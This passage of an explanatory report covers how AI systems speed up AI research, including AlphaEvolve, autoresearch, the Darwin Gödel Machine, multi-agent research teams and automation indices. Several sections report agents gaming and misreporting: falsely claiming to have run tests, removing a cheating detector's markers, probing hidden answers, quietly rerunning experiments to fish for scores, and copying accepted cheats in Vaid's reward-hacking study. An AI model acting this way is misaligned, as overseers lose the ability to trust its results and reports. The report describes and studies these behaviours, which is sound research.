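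Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training method, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes mostly to larger and more relevant datasets. Llama 2 was trained mainly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same amount of compute, to see where the gains came from.

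*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, is close to the test he had in mind. It combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

This supports Millidge's claim for small models, but the claim may not hold for leading models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and many design improvements only help in large training runs. The newest design and data together improved efficiency by about 1.6 times a year, well below the 2.5 times a year that Cunningham and colleagues give for reaching GPT-2's level. The experiment also covered only pre-training and mostly tested better ways of selecting web text, so it can't show how much synthetic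 data contributes.

In its report on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek credits better data and environments with "essentially all" of the gains it observed in post-training. However, DeepSeek had deliberately left its training algorithms unchanged, so they couldn't have contributed much. The result shows that better synthetic data can produce large gains, but not that better algorithms would have produced smaller ones.

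If Millidge is right, AI can speed up progress by writing, selecting and testing training data, without inventing new algorithms. But much of the data he describes is expensive because companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers. He saw the need for so much expert work as a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite research suggesting that better algorithms let models learn more from existing data.

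### Why mathematics and code gain most

A proof checker or software tests can grade a model's attempts with little effort, and they also let developers measure how difficult a problem is. A problem that the model solves in half its attempts is probably useful for training. Most other kinds of tasks have no such measure. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that without one, the tasks a model writes for itself can swing between trivial and impossibly hard. The model also tends to choose familiar subjects and avoid rarer ones, such as subtle metaphors.

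DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fits this pattern, matching leading closed models on standard tests of coding and office work but falling behind on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Research judgement, which can't be checked quickly, is likely to benefit least from AI-generated training data.

Even in mathematics and code, generating data takes a lot of compute. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Harder problems take more compute for each useful example. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts will fail 85% of the time, leaving the model nothing to learn from. DeepSeek now runs millions of environments at once, and generating the agents' attempts competes with other uses of its chips.

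More compute also can't supply facts that nobody has discovered. A model can write a million descriptions of a new alloy without learning its melting point, which someone has to measure. In AI research, testing an idea usually requires training a model.

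## AI systems that build and improve research tools

Testing an idea takes less time and compute when the training code runs faster, fewer chips sit idle, and the agent running the experiment makes fewer mistakes. In the fifth feedback loop, AI improves the tools that make this possible, researchers use them to build a better model, and that model improves the tools further.

AI systems build and improve research tools in two main ways. In evolutionary code search, a model proposes many changes to a program, a verifier scores each version, and the model builds on the best ones. A self-modifying agent rewrites the software around its underlying model, such as its prompts, memory, tools and workflow, but leaves the model unchanged.

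### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system for evolutionary code search. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, a person supplies a complete but possibly very crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then repeats the same cycle:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with a few other earlier programs as inspiration.
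2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
3. A Gemini model writes an edit to the parent. A fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a stronger, slower one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The new program runs on easy tests, and goes on to harder ones only if it does well.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, where it can become a parent in turn.

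AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch, an earlier Google system, changed 10 to 20. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of proposals instead of millions, which makes it practical to use around 100 hours of computing to test each one.

Novikov and colleagues also ran the system with parts switched off. It did worse when it had to start from the original program every time and when it used only a small model. The second result matters for the feedback loop because it means a better model makes the search more productive.

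### What AlphaEvolve gained at Google

**Data-centre scheduling.** Google's scheduler assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine with no free memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. If a job would use half of each on one machine, that machine scores −3. If it would use 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory on another, that machine scores −5.25. The scheduler therefore prefers the first machine, where the job would leave a balanced mix of processor capacity and memory for the next job.

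AlphaEvolve developed the formula in a simulator, and Google checked it on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. Since deployment, the formula has recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

**Training kernels.** A matrix-multiplication kernel splits large matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks good sizes. It timed candidate rules on real TPUs using half of a collection of matrix shapes, and Google kept the other half for the final test. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, or about 14 hours in a two-month run. The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time.

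The search took days, compared with "several months" of expert engineering work according to Novikov and colleagues, or "weeks" according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

**Chip circuits.** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, but the software that converts RTL, the code that describes the circuit, into logic gates had independently found the same saving. The result shows that AlphaEvolve can improve hardware code written by experts, but the change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

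Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for TPU design and had found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, while earlier efforts had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

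### Autoresearch and the systems that followed

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. It keeps one program instead of a database. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one chip, and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, the agent keeps the edit if the score improves and undoes it if not.

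The agent tried some 700 changes in about two days and found 20 that helped. Fortune (2026) reported that the same 20 changes made a larger, though still fairly small, model train 11% faster. Training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Most of the changes adjusted settings, such as constants in the rule that updates the model's parameters. Some only changed the random seed, which can affect a particular run's result by chance but isn't a useful improvement. Karpathy said the work wasn't ground-breaking, but that he had missed these improvements himself and that they added up.

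TTT-Discover, from January 2026, goes further by continuing to train the model on the problem during the search. Its version of a kernel used in the protein-folding system AlphaFold ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the problem judged its strategy similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed.

Developers outside Google no longer need to build such systems from scratch. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). One early customer, the payments company Klarna, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, though Klarna's code probably had far more room for improvement than Gemini's.

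### Agents that rewrite their own software

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after an older theoretical proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so this system tests each change instead (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can execute commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and a model reviews the record of a task that agent failed and suggests an improvement. The agent then edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into the archive even if they score below the best, because later agents may build on them.

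After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view only part of a file, make more precise edits, and write several solutions before choosing one. The improved agents also did better with other underlying models and in programming languages they hadn't practised on.

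Some agents also cheated by claiming to have run tests that they hadn't, so Zhang and colleagues set up a separate experiment that scored agents on avoiding such false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector used to identify them.

The rewriting never changed the model that wrote the code. Newer models have since scored well above 50% on SWE-bench with much simpler software around them, so a better model seems to make many of these aids unnecessary.

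Newer systems also change how they search. AlphaEvolve can let Gemini write and refine part of its own instructions, and its results on matrix multiplication were worse without this feature. EvoX, from 2026, changes its search strategy during a run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined EvoX and three other systems by recording 121 runs of 100 steps each on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. All four systems often restored code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that a model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the runs. The best program at the end was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program.

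### Fixed ceilings and easy improvements

Some tools can be improved only up to a fixed limit. A kernel that runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. If it accounts for 5% of training time, even a perfect version would save only 2.5% of the total, and the agent would have to work on another part of the code to save more.

The supply of easy improvements also runs out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. If the robot can reach a share $\lambda$ of the apples, then

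$$\text{share of apples left} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low branches, which both can reach, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the possible improvements and finds those within its reach ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. With $r_A = 1$ and $r_H = 0.1$ per thousand dollars, the model gives:

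| Budget | Improvements found by the agent alone | Improvements found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 38% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

After the first $5,000, running the agent twice as long gains almost nothing. The best plan in this example is to spend about $1,800 on the agent and the rest on people, because beyond that point people find more per additional dollar than the agent does.

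In this model, each new generation of agents produces a one-time jump, then progress returns to the human rate until a more capable agent arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect actual progress to look smoother, since companies release models often and people's discoveries create new work for agents. Their estimates of how far agents could reach in March 2026 vary from a week of professional work in one place to about a month in another.

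Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar pattern within single runs. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of edit, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. The late adjustments were also easy to replace. On mathematical problems, they took programs from the middle of a run and gave a conventional tuning method 24 attempts to find better settings. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned programs matched or beat the run's final result.

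### METR's expenditure horizon

METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which the agent and people perform equally well, which is just over $5,000 in the example. METR measured it in July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips.

The contest has a long record of human work to compare against. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, according to an earlier METR note (2026). Only four records credited an AI agent, always together with a person, and METR considered none of the four a deep idea. One of those agents, though, noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

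METR estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two leading contributors and having an AI model judge the effort behind each record. Each 1% improvement took an estimated 16 hours or so of work, or roughly $2,500. These figures exclude chip time and the research behind ideas that contributors took from published papers.

METR then ran six models on the contest's code from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds to train the contest's model. Each of the six could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5, with a gain of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

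These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement really cost people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and at $1,000 it would be $120. METR's software was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of most runs' costs. METR thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't have raised the largest gains much, because progress had already slowed.

The test covered agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much they would help a skilled person. Developers have also released stronger models since. Still, human contributors spent about the same on each 1% gain as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so the contest hadn't run out of improvements when the agents slowed down.

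Small improvements can still add up. The contest's first 77 records brought a 31-fold speedup, and METR attributes a factor of about 21 to shallow or moderately difficult ideas. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ones.

### Scores that miss the real goal

An agent can also raise its score without improving the tool. In METR's test, Opus 4.8 gained about half a percent by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target error. The contest's maintainer rejected this change as too brittle. He would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster data loader, which the agent found by timing each training step.

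The same problem appeared when Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from the programming contests on private test cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their programs improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 rating points while ShinkaEvolve lost about as many.

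Agents can also inflate their results by exploiting random variation between runs. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a better training method and found that the agents repeated nearly identical runs until one happened to score well. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its report.

Repeated measurements and hidden tests can catch many of these tricks, but deciding what to measure is harder. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. A faster search doesn't shorten this work, which requires research judgement.

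### Which gains reach the next model

A better tool speeds up model development only if someone uses it in training or research, and the route can be short or long:

| Improvement | Route to the next model |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel rule | Direct: Gemini's training takes 1% less time |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula | Partial: the 0.7% of compute recovered serves all of Google's work |
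| AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit | Slow: it has to wait for the new chip |
| Autoresearch's settings | Uncertain: they may not help in much larger models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's software | Indirect: the present agent writes better code, but its model is unchanged |

Small contests can produce ideas that are useful for training large models. For the NanoGPT contest, a human invented Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters. Muon has since helped train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. None of the contest records credited to AI systems has had a comparable effect.

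Even the most direct gain in the table is small next to ordinary progress. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as it did for reaching GPT-2's level, a 1% saving equals about four days of progress. AI would have to find dozens of such savings a year, or a few much larger ones, to change the overall pace noticeably.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI could become much better at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others, and the kinds it can't do would then limit the feedback loop. A model that writes excellent kernels, for instance, may be no better than its predecessor at choosing training data. Novikov and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the loop could be strengthened by training the next model on what AlphaEvolve achieves through search, so that the model can reach similar results with less searching.

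## Teams of AI agents doing research

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch improve a program after someone has chosen it and defined a score for it. A research project also involves finding a question, planning experiments and deciding which results to trust. In the sixth feedback loop, several AI agents share this work. Better models make more capable agents, so a team can do more of the research needed to build the next model.

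### How a team divides the work

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a simple team of six agents that they built to produce machine-learning papers. Each agent had its own job:

1. The idea agent combined insights from two existing papers.
2. The hypothesis agent turned the idea into claims that an experiment could disprove.
3. The planning agent wrote step-by-step instructions, which a separate coding agent, Claude Code, carried out.
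4. The evaluation agent checked whether the experiment had really tested the hypothesis and whether the statistics were sound.
5. If the results failed this check, the revision agent decided whether to change the idea, change the hypotheses or ask another model for advice.
6. The outlining agent planned the paper, and Claude Code wrote it.

The agents worked from a shared folder that held the idea, plans, code and results. Each agent received a list of the files and chose which to read.

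A larger system also has to choose between projects. *Agon*, for example, runs many at once. One agent drafts each idea, proposal, experiment or paper, and another criticises it. The main difficulty, according to *Agon* (2026), is deciding which projects should advance and which should stop. If a verifier can score the results, the system can continue with the best one; otherwise, an agent has to choose.

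Some systems put one agent in charge. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), a lead agent guides research agents that have specialised roles and share what they learn. When these teams optimised kernels for graphics chips, their kernels took 2% to 28% less time to run than those from agents working separately, and 1% to 34% less than those from agents that shared their findings but had no specialised roles.

### From The AI Scientist to the systems of 2026

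In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, an early attempt to automate machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. Google followed in 2025 with its AI co-scientist, which helps scientists develop hypotheses and research proposals and uses a tournament to compare ideas. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) notes that both systems depend on agents criticising results, but that language models often score such work more generously than people do. A team of agents that judges its own ideas may therefore continue with weak ones.

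*AgentRxiv* (2025) let several teams of agents, which it calls laboratories, read one another's papers. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark. A single laboratory reached 78.2% with 40 papers, so tripling the number of papers raised the score by only 1.6 percentage points.

Trehan and Chopra's team, using models from 2025, pursued four ideas, and three failed. In one case, a training run hit time limits after completing only 1% of its steps, and the coding agent switched to a simpler method that no longer tested the original idea. People stopped most of the failed experiments themselves, so the revision agent rarely had a chance to act. The fourth idea became a paper at a conference for AI-written research that accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

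Many newer systems give each agent the whole job instead of one stage of it. The agents propose ideas, run experiments and read one another's results, often without a leader. People still usually set the goal, according to the August 2026 review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports the best-known test of a team of AI agents doing research. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

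The experiment measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The student is the strong model after it has learned from the weak teacher. The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers instead. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that scores 79.4% has recovered 97%.

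In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and the researchers' baseline code, and the agents shared findings on a forum and code through a common store. A remote server held the correct answers and scored the agents' predictions. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. After five days and a combined 800 agent-hours, the agents had recovered 97% of the gap. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per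 agent-hour.

The agents found several methods that worked well. One compared the weak teacher's answers with the strong model's internal representation of each example, then trained the strong model on the half of the data where the two agreed best. It recovered 75% of the gap. Some successful methods followed directions the researchers had expected to fail.

The comparison with people has some limits. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. And because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, they could tune their methods to the test data.

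Tests on new data are therefore more informative. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened results on code.

Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the production test doesn't show how well the 97% method would have worked. The researchers suspect they didn't extract enough information from the larger model, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had practised on.

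Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and the score. It deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on several public benchmarks of alignment failures, where success is also measurable.

Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for weak research judgement by trying very many ideas. That was practical here because each training run took less than two hours. It would be much harder if each idea needed weeks of training on thousands of chips.

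Even with a clear score, the agents tried to raise it without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Other agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks and disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents found new tricks after each fix.

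### What a hundred agents can do

Adding agents usually increases a team's output by less than the number of agents. A simple way to describe this is

$$\text{output} = N^{\lambda}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and one agent's output is 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, a hundred agents do a hundred times as much as one. If it is 0.5, output grows as the square root of the number of agents:

| Agents | Output | Output per agent |
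|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 |

A hundred agents then produce ten times as much as one agent, at a hundred times the running cost. Doubling their output would take 300 more agents. The result depends heavily on the exponent $\lambda$. If it were 0.7, the same hundred agents would produce 25 times as much as one.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses this exponent in its model of AI progress and calls the effect "stepping on toes". The exponent's value for AI agents is very uncertain. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) writes that researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, and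 measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period.

### Duplicated ideas and shared blind spots

Copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game together, 18 gave their first branch of the code the same name. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents that weren't assigned different starting directions quickly converged on a few methods and made much less progress than agents that were, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers.

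Agents that share notes can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run in which four agents rewrote a software library in assembly language. Two of them chose the same next feature and built it two minutes apart, before either could see the other's attempt. Within 13 minutes they had duplicated a second feature, even though one had claimed it in the notes. The other would have known only if it had reread the right note. Neither duplicate improved the best score. The paper instead proposes a system in which an adviser assigns each experiment.

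If agents share a blind spot, asking more of them for an opinion adds little. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent opinions a team is worth:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. With $\rho$ at 0.1, a hundred agents are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a thousand to fewer than ten. This limit is stricter than the square root, which keeps growing as agents are added.

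In one set of tests, 30 agents that debated hard multiple-choice questions produced no more variety than one agent. On difficult arithmetic problems, debate reduced the team's effective size from about six agents to fewer than two. Mixing different models helped. The tests used mostly small open models answering short questions, so the numbers may not apply to research teams.

Agents in a team can also fail to share what only one of them knows. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, but groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%.

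### Getting stuck, and getting in each other's way

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou et al., 2026) compared different ways of spending the same budget. On a programming contest problem, four agents working separately scored 21% higher on average than one agent that ran for longer, but they had no advantage on a task that involved improving a small language model's training.

All the arrangements eventually slowed down, including a team whose members could see one another's work. Agents made smaller changes as their histories grew, and in the team a typical change shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30. Tan and colleagues then deleted everything except the best solution and restarted all the agents from it. On the contest problem, restarting raised a stalled team's score by 9.2%, compared with 1.4% when the agents continued, and cost about 40% less.

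In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent often got stuck at very different scores. They periodically started several agents with the existing files but an empty conversation, and continued with the most successful one. Across 13 tasks, this method scored higher than taking the best of several separate runs on the same budget. Developers could therefore reduce some of the limits on teamwork by changing how they manage the agents' memory.

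Agents that depend on one another's code can make conflicting changes. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game. As teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 grew, the share of their changes that reached the main program fell steeply, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. The games were all bad, but the comparison suggests that newer models can make larger teams practical.

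Coordination also adds overhead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared four kinds of team with a single agent and measured overhead of 58% to 515%. The team with the least overhead also amplified errors the most, by a factor of 17. Agents can reduce errors by checking more of each other's work, but this leaves less of the budget for research.

### Steps that must wait for one another

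Some research can't go faster however well the agents cooperate. Suppose a project needs three experiments that take two days each, and the agents need the result of each one to design the next. The project takes at least six days with one agent or with a thousand. Extra agents can try more versions of each experiment at once, which may improve the result but won't produce it sooner. Trammell makes the same point about training runs, in which many calculations have to wait for earlier ones.

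Parallel work helps most when the experiments are independent and each agent has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested ideas on its own robot and could copy successful methods from the others. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a good way to train the robots. In an AI laboratory, by contrast, extra agents have to compete for the same chips unless the company buys more.

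### Cheating that spreads between agents

A shared record can spread cheating as well as good ideas. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Vaid fixed the main predictions and analyses in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code for specific test inputs or changing the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

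When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any teammates' submissions to read. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling the agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

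Review gave limited protection against cheating, because rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from learning how it worked. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, went on to cheat. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

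The timing of warnings mattered. After an honest teammate warned them in the team chat about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

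Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem.

These rates may not apply to ordinary research teams. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task had a test that only a cheat could pass, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat more may depend on the task.

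Vaid recommends that a system label a solution as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, but leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop cheating from spreading. Restarting from the best solution, as Tan and colleagues do, would remove most traces of cheating but would keep a cheat that scored highest.

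## How close AI is to developing models on its own

The research teams described so far worked toward goals that people had chosen, usually with a score that people had defined. In the last feedback loop, which is what Anthropic means by RSI, a model would also choose the goals, then design, train and test its successor without help. In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

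### What people still do in each phase

Epoch AI divides research into six phases, which a model would have to take over to develop models on its own. The table lists each phase with OpenAI's success rates for agents working unaided.

| Phase | What a model would have to do alone | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose the research agenda, divide the chips, approve the main training run | People do nearly all of it |
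| Design | Invent improvements and plan experiments to test them | People supply most of the central ideas |
| Build | Write the code and make the datasets | Agents succeed at 43% of research infrastructure tasks |
| Run | Launch training runs and keep them healthy | Agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of launches |
| Analyse | Tell real improvements from noise and work out what they mean | Agents succeed at 58% of tasks |
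| Communicate | Pass on findings so that later work can use them | Agents succeed at 69% of tasks |

Someone had already chosen and described all of these tasks, so agents could reach 100% in the last four phases and still depend on people to decide what was worth building. People at OpenAI also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and a company might have people keep making those decisions even if a model could make them well.

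OpenAI has asked its researchers where the ideas behind its two latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea without Codex but said it only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

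These are recollections from inside one company, but other companies publish even less. Sarma and colleagues found that no leading laboratory systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page document that OpenAI published about the models' abilities and risks doesn't mention this contribution, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

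### Automation levels and Anthropic's index

Epoch AI's task list came with a scale for how much of a task AI does. Anthropic has adopted it and labels the levels AL0 to AL5:

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1: marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| AL2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the work and reviews everything |
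| AL3: collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| AL4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5: autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which applies this scale to the company's own work. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

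When Claude "leads" research at AL4, a person still sets the task and approves the result. Claude could therefore lead all of Anthropic's research and still be unable to build its successor. To reach AL5, it would have to find a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

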